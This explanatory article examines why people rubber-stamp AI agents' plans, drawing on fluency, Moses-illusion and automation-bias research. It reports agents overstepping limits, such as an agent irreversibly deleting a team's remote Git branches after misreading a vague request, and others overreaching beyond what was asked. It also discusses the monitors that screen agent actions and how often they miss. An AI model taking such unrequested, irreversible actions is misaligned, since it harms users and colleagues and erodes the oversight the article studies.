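# Fluency and rubber-stamping when humans review plans written by AI agents

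## What a reviewer of an agent's plan has to catch

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. It can run commands, edit files, fill in forms or send messages. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent broadly as an AI system with tools that let it act. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they work in. An agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts, and repeats this until it has finished the task or needs to ask something. For example, an agent given the receipts from a business trip would transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and the vendor, choose a category and submit the claim through the employer's system.

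A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but a claim that an agent has wrongly submitted is already in the system. Before acting, agents therefore often show people a text, such as a plan or a restatement. A **plan** is the list of steps the agent says it will take. A **restatement** is the agent's account, in its own words, of what the person has asked it to do. The **reviewer** is the person who approves, edits or rejects a plan, a restatement or a single action. With everyday agents, the reviewer is usually whoever made the request.

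Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a plan mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can accept the plan, edit it, or send the agent back to keep planning. The older arrangement is the **permission prompt**, a request for the user to approve one action, such as a single command. A long task may need dozens of these, and people start to tune them out. This decline in scrutiny over many similar requests is **approval fatigue**. Anthropic introduced plan mode partly to avoid it, by having users judge the overall strategy instead of each step.

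A user who approves a plan can choose to continue in auto mode, where a second model screens the agent's actions in place of the user and the software prompts the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. If they do, the plan may be the last thing a person checks until the work is over, so a lot depends on that one review.

An agent may restate a request for reasons other than letting the user check its understanding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends that an agent open a long task with a sentence or two acknowledging the request and stating its first step, so that the wait feels shorter. The user may take this message as an invitation to correct the agent, but it wasn't designed to reveal misunderstandings.

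The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), writing about automated decisions in general, calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes rather than being a symbolic gesture. By that standard, plan approval is useful only if reviewers stop or change some of the plans that would have gone wrong. **Rubber-stamping** is approval without an examination that could have revealed an error. One suspected cause is **automation bias**, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself.

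### One request, two readings

Programmers keep their code in a repository, usually with a tool called Git, and do separate pieces of work on separate branches. A branch often has a local copy on the programmer's own computer and a remote copy on a server that the whole team uses. Deleting the local copy only tidies that programmer's computer, but if the remote copy is deleted, the rest of the team will no longer find the branch on the server.

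**Misread intent** is a gap between what the person wanted and what the agent set out to do, even if it does that well. For example, a user might type "clean up old branches" and mean the local copies, while the agent sets out to delete the remote ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident, adapted from the company's internal incident log. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a delete. Anthropic objected that the request was vague, that the deletion was irreversible, and that the user may have meant only the local branches.

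Now let the agent write a restatement first. The wording is invented:

> I'll tidy up the repository by removing branches that are no longer needed. First I'll list the branches and pick out those that have been merged into main or have had no activity for 90 days. Then I'll delete them, leaving main and all active work untouched.

Every sentence of this plan fits both readings. The error is the missing "local" or "remote" before "branches". The user is thinking of local copies and reads it as "my branches", but the agent is about to act on the team's. "The repository" doesn't help either, because people use that name for both the copy on their own machine and the one on the server.

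The details about merging into main, the 90-day limit and leaving active work untouched only settle which branches count as old. They make the restatement read as if someone had thought the job through, but it omits where the branches are, which determines whether colleagues lose anything. A colleague's half-finished branch from the spring, for example, would meet the 90-day rule. The text has **fluency**, meaning that it is easy to read and understand, and **plausibility**, meaning that it fits what the reader expects, whether or not it is right.

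Compare a version that exposes the difference:

> I'll delete 14 branches from the shared server, so the rest of the team won't be able to fetch them from there. The copies on your own computer will stay.

The phrase "from the shared server" names the target. The last sentence probably helps the user more, because the copies on their own computer are the ones they wanted gone. The user can catch the error here by noticing that contradiction, whereas in the polished version they would have to notice a missing word.

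An agent can state an assumption only if it has recognized it as one. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests prompting agents to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and stop for the user before anything irreversible or destructive. But an agent that never noticed "branches" was ambiguous won't state which location it assumed. Even if it stops before the deletion, it might ask "Shall I delete the old branches now?", which again fits both readings. Always naming the target looks more dependable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide comes close to this when it recommends asking for implementation plans that name the files, systems and other resources involved and list the open questions.

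A reviewer who can read Git commands would also see the error in the command itself. Deleting a local branch takes `git branch -d`, while deleting a remote one takes `git push origin --delete`, where "push origin" shows the difference that the prose hid.

Real restatements show the same pattern. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked whether a web page of memes could have pagination. The agent agreed to add pagination and mentioned, among the details, that it would make the page scrollable. The word "scrollable" was the only clue, and an easy one to miss, that the agent would build a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls down. After it did, the developer replied by asking how to get to the next page.

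A misreading like this may not cause a crash. The deletion succeeds, and Git reports success. A **silent defect** is an error that causes no visible failure, so it can be found only by examination. The user might discover this one when they see that the local branches are still there, or a colleague might discover it first.

### Misread intent, unworkable plans and harmful actions

An agent could understand that the user meant local copies and still write a plan that would not work. For example, Git will not delete the branch the user has open, so a plan that overlooks this will fail partway. Or the plan might be sound except for one harmful action, such as force-deleting a local branch that holds the only copy of a week's work.

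Catching these faults takes different kinds of knowledge. To see that a plan won't work, the reviewer has to know something about the task. To stop a harmful action, the reviewer has to recognise danger, which often doesn't require knowing what the user asked for. Only the requester can check for misread intent, because it depends on what they had in mind and there is no answer key. This check takes no technical skill, since requesters know which branches they meant.

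Tang and colleagues offer some idea of how these faults divide in practice. They examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The most common fault, at 38.33%, was violating a constraint that the developer had stated outright. Misread intent figured in 26.95% of episodes, faulty implementation of the right task in 17.82%, and overreach beyond the request in 10.20%. In 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, the researchers traced the misreading to a gap in the request, which the agent had filled with a reasonable but wrong assumption. These figures count only faults that developers noticed and objected to in writing, so they don't show how often misread intent goes unnoticed.

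One episode can also fall into several categories. One developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the aspect ratio, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Tang and colleagues labelled this as both overreach and misread intent. Similarly, Anthropic traces the branch deletion to a misinterpreted instruction and also files it under overeager behaviour, meaning the agent took more initiative than the user would have approved.

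Most experiments on reviewers test whether people catch unworkable plans or harmful actions, because it is harder to test whether they notice that an agent has misread their intent. The researcher would have to know what the participant privately wanted, and participants mostly work on tasks that someone else gave them.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks to carry out with an agent, and let some of them edit its plan before it ran. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 against a fixed sequence of correct actions, marking it down for uncovered requirements, bad format, mismatched actions or missing details. One task mentions an important meeting next Wednesday, then asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow and a return tomorrow night. A traveller who had really written that request would know whether the dates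 were a mistake, whereas a participant can only compare the plan with the text. That comparison can catch misreadings where the plan departs from the written request, but not those that depend on what the request leaves out.

The controlled study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is less directly relevant to misread intent. Testers worked through a coding session in which the researchers had swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The command would be wrong for any user with any request, so the study mainly measures whether people read prompts and recognise danger. If people approve such commands because they aren't reading, they won't catch a subtle misreading of their request either. But rejecting the commands wouldn't show that they can catch one, because someone can read the polished restatement about branches with full attention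 and still accept it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) includes an incidental example of an agent misreading a request. Participants asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which changes the price. Only two of the twelve participants noticed, one of them because the software flagged it. The researchers did not score this as a mistake because they treated the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise.

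### Why an approval rate does not measure scrutiny

Three quantities help describe how well a reviewer does. The **detection rate** is the share of flawed items that the reviewer catches. The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. The **base rate** is the share of reviewed items that are flawed, which depends on the agent and its tasks, not on the reviewer.

Detection and false alarms need separate measures because a reviewer can catch every flaw by rejecting everything. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people overseeing AI. The theory separates a reviewer's ability to distinguish flawed items from sound ones and their readiness to reject items in general. Automated reviewers face the same trade-off. In Anthropic's tests of the model that screens actions in auto mode,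 a strict first stage missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Companies that run agents can easily measure the approval rate, but a high rate doesn't prove that nobody is looking. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are flawed, and two reviewers each reject 30, so both approve 97%. One is careful and catches all 10 flawed requests, along with 20 sound ones that looked suspicious. The other rejects 30 at random and catches 0.3 flawed requests on average.

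| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed requests rejected, of 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Sound requests rejected, of 990 | 20 | 29.7 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 3% |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - bd - (1-b)f.$$

When $b$ is 1%, catching every flawed request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Nearly all the remaining variation comes from $f$, the handling of sound requests. A perfect reviewer, who rejects only the 10 flawed requests, would approve 99%, more than the random reviewer.

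The 97% figure is realistic. Anthropic reports it for permission prompts in Claude Code and takes it as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but users who read every line would produce the same figure.

To get from approvals to a detection rate, someone has to know which items were flawed. Experimenters manage this by planting the flaws themselves. For a harmful command that is simple enough. For misread intent, the planted text has to be wrong about something that the participant actually wants.

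## Why fluent and plausible text is easy to accept

Psychologists have found several ways attentive readers can end up accepting wrong or ambiguous text, such as the polished restatement about old branches. Most of the experiments are decades old and used trivia questions, household objects and ambiguous sentences, so any conclusion about agents' plans is an inference from quite different material.

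### Ease of reading and judged truth

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements were in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict and the easy-to-read ones true significantly more often, even though the colour of the text had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

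The usual explanation is that familiar material is easier to process, so when a claim is easy to process, people take that ease as a sign that they have seen it before. A claim that seems familiar then feels like one that others believe.

The effect of colour was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process, and a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found an effect of about 0.49. Print is only one source of ease. In *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009), Alter and Oppenheimer argue that many kinds of ease, including simple wording, sway judgment in much the same way. Schwarz et al. (2020) distinguish how easy a text is to perceive from how easy it is to understand. Ease of understanding matters more for an agent's plan, and AI text tends to be easy to understand. In *Humans can learn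 to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI text easier to read than the human one in about 70% of pairs.

This predicts that reviewers will approve a smoothly written plan slightly more often than a clumsy one with the same steps, whether or not the steps are right. The prediction is most convincing when the reviewer has little else to go on. Someone who has never heard of Osorno might rely on a feeling of ease, but a user knows which branches they meant, and that knowledge would be enough to judge the plan if they thought to use it.

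Experience can also change how readers interpret text that is easy to process. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate easy processing with falsehood, which reversed the usual tendency to judge easily processed statements as true. The reversal occurred more readily when the ease came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. A user whose agent often writes polished text that is wrong might therefore learn to distrust polish, while a user whose agent is usually right would learn to trust it.

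Even if easy text lowers scrutiny, showing plans in a hard-to-read font would probably annoy reviewers without making them more careful. Alter et al. reported in 2007 that people reasoned better about logic problems in a degraded font, and relied less on first impressions even when they were merely furrowing their brows. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the best-known experiment of this kind, on counterintuitive maths problems, with 16 replication attempts. They found no effect on how many problems people solved, though the fonts slowed people down a little.

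### A wrong word that fits the theme

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. In *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner (2002) tabulated their results alongside two decades of later experiments. Participants missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time when answering questions, though that figure rests on only four questions. They missed it 26.5% of the time when judging statements true or false, a task closer to approving a plan.

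Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe the best-supported explanation for why readers overlook a wrong name. Readers first check roughly whether a sentence fits what they know, and they inspect the words closely only if that check fails. When a question asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, the name passes the rough check because Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God and whose story involves water. If the question names Nixon instead, readers notice the error.

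People are also more likely to miss an error that fits the surrounding story. In an experiment by Barton and Sanford (1993), which Büttner also tabulates, people were asked where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the wording, 73% to 93% noticed that survivors would be alive when the accident was a bicycle crash, but only 26% to 46% did when it was a plane crash. Many readers apparently accepted the question because they associate plane crashes with burials.

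A restatement will usually pass this kind of rough check, because the agent takes its topic, and often its words, from the request. In the pagination example, "scrollable" was the wrong word, but it fits with long web pages just as Moses fits with the Bible. The account predicts that reviewers will most often miss the errors closest to what they wanted, such as the right report for the wrong quarter. They should notice a plan to delete an unrelated project more easily, just as people notice the error when the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

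Warnings help less than one might expect. Reder and Kusbit (1991) told people to take each question literally and flag the distorted ones, and they still missed 24% to 35% of them. Emphasizing the wrong word seems to help more. Brédart and Modolo (1988) compared sentences like "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind" with sentences that put some other word after "It was". Readers missed the wrong name 9.2% of the time when it was emphasized and 34.1% when it wasn't. This suggests that a plan should put the target of an action where the sentence draws attention to it. However, some of the gain may come from readers becoming more willing to object to anything. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) varied emphasis with capital letters, and according to Büttner's notes, at least part of the effect came from such a shift.

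Song and Schwarz found the same sort of trade-off with fonts. In an experiment with 32 students, 88% fell for the Moses question in an easy font and 53% in a hard one. But correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland also dropped, from 88% in the easy font to 53% in the hard one. The hard font seems to have made people doubt their first answer, whether or not it was right. In a second experiment, with 60 students and a question about Joshua and the whale, 47% fell for the question in the easy font and 23% in the hard one, but the drop on the Switzerland question was no longer significant. The samples are small, and since the maths experiment failed, these results deserve some suspicion.

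The Moses illusion also needs a wrong word on the page, and the restatement about branches has none.

### Feeling that one understands how something works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and answered a question that required knowing the mechanism. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Later researchers have found it in novices, experts and children.

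The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Although a plan is a procedure, judging whether it will work requires understanding mechanisms, because the reviewer has to know what the steps will do to the system. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Similarly, a reviewer can understand the step "move the customer table to the new database" without knowing what will happen to orders that arrive during the move.

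Explanations from an AI system can make people feel they understand more without improving their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who take advice from chatbots, cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood a system after reading its explanations but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised people's sense of understanding by about half a standard deviation, which accounted for at least part of a rise in trust. A reviewer who says that an agent's process looked reasonable may be describing this sense of understanding.

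Reviewers will probably feel they understand a plan until they have to explain how it would work. Asking them to explain it would help most when the plan is unworkable, but it might not reveal that the agent misread the user's intent. Asked to explain the plan about old branches, the user might say that it finds branches nobody needs and deletes them from their computer. They would find this easy to explain because they would be filling the gap in the plan with what they wanted.

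### Reading one's own meaning into the words

The psychologist Boaz Keysar (2007) argues that listeners routinely interpret what they hear from their own perspective, and that speakers do little to rule out other interpretations.

*Illusion of Transparency* recounts an experiment in which Keysar and Bly (1995) taught some participants that the old idiom "the goose hangs high" means the future looks good, and others that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought that a listener who hadn't been told the meaning would infer the one they had learned. A user who reads "branches" as "my branches" is in a similar position, since nothing in the sentence prompts them to look for a second meaning.

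Keysar and Henly, in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), had speakers read ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", aloud to a listener while trying to convey one particular meaning. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous. They thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that listeners had actually understood 61% of the time. Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

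A larger preregistered experiment found a much wider gap. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sat back to back and exchanged 12 ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. Listeners picked the intended meaning 44% of the time but thought they had done so 85% of the time. In 61% of exchanges both people believed they had succeeded, and in about half of those the listener had the wrong meaning.

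Those rates shouldn't be applied to agents, because the researchers assigned the meanings at random and left tone of voice as the only clue, whereas an agent has the rest of the request and often the user's files. But a user and an agent may well still interpret the same words differently without either detecting the mismatch. With plan approval, the user can make the error twice, first by writing a vague request that seems clear and then by reading the agent's vague restatement as confirmation.

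Keysar and Henly also played recordings to 37 other people who knew what the speaker meant. These overhearers put the success rate at 56%, slightly below the true figure, so knowing the intended meaning is not enough to make someone overconfident. Keysar and Henly attribute the speakers' overconfidence to the act of speaking. If they are right, a colleague who knows what the user wants might judge a restatement better than the user who wrote the request. The reviewer's task is probably harder than the one in these experiments, because reviewers usually don't know that a sentence is ambiguous, and everyone in the experiments did.

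Further evidence comes from games in which one person follows directions from someone who can't see all the objects. Carter, Epley and colleagues, in *Closeness communication bias increased egocentrism among friends versus strangers*, found that people following a friend's directions were more likely than people following a stranger's to look at and reach for an object that only they could see. Perhaps users are also less careful with an agent they have worked with for months, although these experiments involved only people. Rubio-Fernández (2016) questions what such games measure, because players can score perfectly on the standard version just by directing their attention well, without thinking about what the other person knows. Rubio-Fernández also found signs that players do keep track of the other person's point of view, so egocentric reading is a tendency that people can correct, but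 only if they have some reason to.

### Tests on text written by AI

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all long since superseded. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its own answer, and readers never saw this probability. Across two experiments, 301 Americans read questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each person judged 40 questions, which the researchers chose to range from low to high model confidence.

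The score for each kind of confidence is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities were fairly informative about which answers were right, but the prose conveyed very little of that information to readers.

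In the second experiment, each explanation opened by expressing low, medium or high certainty and came in one of three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third and shortest kind gave no reasons, only a line such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Different participants saw the same question and answer with different styles of explanation, so style could vary while correctness stayed the same.

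Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a single line and no explanation. The researchers conclude that people read shallowly and used length as a cue. They also suspect that models learn to write long explanations partly because their training rewards the explanations people prefer.

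A longer explanation also contains more arguments, so length isn't quite the same as polish. The readers mostly didn't know the physics and history they were judging, much like the students wondering where Osorno is. When the readers overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to those questions. A user reviewing a restatement of their own request has knowledge that these readers lacked.

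Readers responded sensibly to stated doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Stated doubt offers little protection, however, when the agent hasn't noticed that a request is ambiguous.

Newer experiments have tried to separate polish from correctness. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared true summaries with fabricated ones, including one about a fictional "Hua Dynasty", written to match them in length, tone and scholarly style. Without any label or other aid, the 81 participants rated the fabrications 6.28 out of 10 for truth on average and the true summaries 5.78, a difference that was not significant. One participant judged accuracy by how the text "was worded and flowed". In the condition without aids, however, the true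 text was always about quantum computing, while the fabrications were about silk and matcha, so topic may have affected the ratings. The experiment also had no clumsily written versions, so it can't show how much of the belief came from polish.

Other studies found similar results with ordinary AI answers instead of matched fakes. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), readers rated the accuracy of correct answers on gardening, maths and medicine at 3.77 on average, and incorrect ones at 3.62. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), lay readers' ratings did not differ significantly between answers experts had called perfect and answers experts had faulted.

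Varying a text's polish while keeping its truth constant is harder. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) came close by passing texts about artificial sweeteners through about 100 rounds of AI rewriting. Readers found the rewritten texts more credible and trustworthy than the originals, whether the original was hedged or assertive. But the rewriting also made hedged language more assertive, so the content did not stay quite the same. This is a general problem with using AI to add polish. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar, which suggests that restatements may change meaning too.

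An explanation can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer without changing the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), half of the AI's answers were right, and participants accepted more of its answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Giving reasons for each step of a plan could have the same effect, though both experiments used questions with a correct answer that the participants didn't know.

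### Which account fits a missed misreading

Egocentric interpretation fits the branch example best. The user fills in the missing word with what they intended, so the text seems to agree with them. This can happen even when every sentence is true and the reader is attentive and knows the subject. A physician in *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), an interview study of AI advice on diabetes, described a similar omission in the chatbot's answers, which might sound professional but sometimes lacked the context that makes an answer safe.

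The Moses illusion is the better explanation when the plan does contain a wrong word, as with "scrollable". The illusion of explanatory depth is more relevant to plans that won't work. Fluency probably adds to all of these by making a second look seem unnecessary, but the direct evidence that ease of reading makes text seem truer comes from short statements, mostly factual ones like those about cities. None of them concerned anyone's private intentions. The experiments on AI text used longer passages, but they varied ease of reading together with length, added reasons or tone.

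The explanations also suggest different fixes. If ease of reading were the main problem, making the prose harder to read would help, but the font trials give little reason to expect that. If readers miss a wrong word that fits the theme, the plan should put the important word where they will look at it. But if readers are filling in a word that isn't there, there is nothing to emphasize, so the plan has to state both possibilities.

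## Automation bias, rare errors and the cost of checking

Those explanations apply only if the reviewer reads the plan. Many reviewers may barely look at it, because the agent is usually right and they have other work to do. This habit is partly a mistake and partly a sensible use of time, and psychologists studied it in control rooms and cockpits long before language models existed.

### Watching a machine that usually works

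*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches for trouble. Attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, so monitoring gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking an approval button takes even less attention.

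Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't verify them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The same problem applies to a reviewer judging whether an agent's plan will work. It applies less to checking whether the agent misread the user's intent, since users remain the authority on what they wanted.

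Researchers call poor monitoring of a machine that people assume is working "complacency". In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping and traced both to attention. They found that both affect experts and novices, and that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of failure in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and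 map were always accurate.

Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. A gauge or the map on the same screen contradicted each wrong instruction, but students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%, and only one student followed none.

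Skitka calls the first kind of failure an omission error and the second a commission error. Both have counterparts in plan review. A user makes an omission error if they assume there is nothing to settle because the agent didn't ask which branches they meant. They make a commission error if they approve a plan that conflicts with what they asked for.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

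They also did better with the aid than without it. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the total minus the 88 events.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Relying on the aid was a good policy if every event matters equally, but a terrible one if one of the 12 is a fault that brings down the aircraft. A student who used the prompts and still watched the gauges would have done better than both groups, but the joystick task also needed attention.

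In a follow-up with 144 students, none of the measures the researchers tried had a significant effect on omission errors. They told some students that they must verify every instruction, explained automation bias to others, added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half, and gave some a co-pilot.

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this research to AI agents. They point out that an agent's user has to do their own work while supervising the agent, much as the students also had to steer with a joystick. They also argue that long use of agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them. The flight experiment didn't test that claim, since it ended after eight short flights.

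### Flaws that seldom turn up

The aid in that experiment failed on 12 events in 100. If an agent misreads only one request in 50, its mistakes are even harder to catch, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers scan mock X-rays of baggage for forbidden objects. When the objects were less frequent, people spent less time searching and missed more of them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone can raise the share of missed targets from 10% to 30–40%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards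 when they are rare.

The drop can be much steeper when targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

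Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell a target from a non-target stayed about the same, but their threshold for reporting a target shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

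A higher threshold for rejecting plans can be reasonable when flawed plans are rare. Suppose each plan gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is, and these impressions form two bell curves, one for flawed plans and one for sound plans, two standard deviations apart. If half the plans are flawed, the reviewer makes the fewest errors by rejecting every plan past the midpoint between the curves, which catches 84% of flawed plans and rejects 16% of sound ones. If only 2% are flawed, the same threshold produces about 159 errors in 1,000 plans, nearly all of them false alarms. A reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible would raise the threshold until the total fell to about 18, but would then catch only 17% of the flawed plans.

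Deliberate strategy only partly explains why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They traced misses of the rare targets mainly to wandering attention.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether each answer was right, but this also increased false alarms.

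Plan review differs from these tasks in a way that could weaken or even reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they were right, presumably because this taught them how rare the targets were. In some experiments where people sort items one at a time without such feedback, the shift goes the other way, and people stretch a category to cover borderline cases as it becomes rarer. Judging a plan is arguably closer to sorting than to searching a picture, so a reviewer who rarely sees a bad plan and rarely hears how the approved ones turned out might start objecting to trivial problems instead of approving everything.

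### When careful reading is worth the time

Fewest errors is a poor goal when a missed flaw costs far more than a false alarm. A simple model weighs the time that careful reading takes against the losses it prevents. Let $p$ be the chance that a plan is flawed, which across many plans is the base rate. Let $d$ be the detection rate when the reviewer reads carefully and $s$ the detection rate when they skim. $L$ is the loss if a flawed plan goes ahead, and $c$ is the extra time that careful reading takes. Careful reading pays when

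$$p\,(d-s)\,L > c.$$

The left side is the average loss that careful reading prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of plans are flawed, careful reading catches 50% of the flaws, skimming catches 10%, and careful reading takes five minutes longer. Then careful reading catches a flaw that skimming would miss in 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8% of plans.

| Loss from a flawed plan | Average loss prevented per plan | Extra reading time | Better choice |
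|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | about 1 minute | 5 minutes | skim |
| 40 hours | about 19 minutes | 5 minutes | read carefully |

If a flawed plan wastes two hours, careful reading saves time overall only when more than about 10% of plans are flawed. If the share of flawed plans stays at 2%, each one has to waste more than about 10 hours before careful reading saves time.

The wording of a plan enters the model through $d-s$. In the polished restatement about old branches, the error is a missing word, so careful reading may barely help. If careful reading raised the detection rate only from 10% to 15%, it would prevent an average of 2.4 minutes of loss per plan, even with 40 hours at stake, so spending five minutes on it would not be worthwhile. The version that names the shared server helps mainly by raising $s$, because the user can see the error at a glance.

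The model treats $d$ as fixed, but the search experiments suggest that it may fall as flaws become rarer. Suppose a better agent misreads 0.5% of requests instead of 2%. With 40 hours at stake, careful reading now prevents an average of 4.8 minutes of loss per plan, slightly less than the time it takes. If rarity also lowers $d$ from 0.5 to 0.3, careful reading prevents only 2.4 minutes. Users of better agents would then have good reason to stop reading carefully, much as Bainbridge's operators stopped watching. They would still lose less time on average, because skimming the better agent's plans loses about 11 minutes per plan, while carefully reading the worse agent's plans loses 29 minutes, including the reading time. But the 11-minute average comes from rare losses of 40 hours each.

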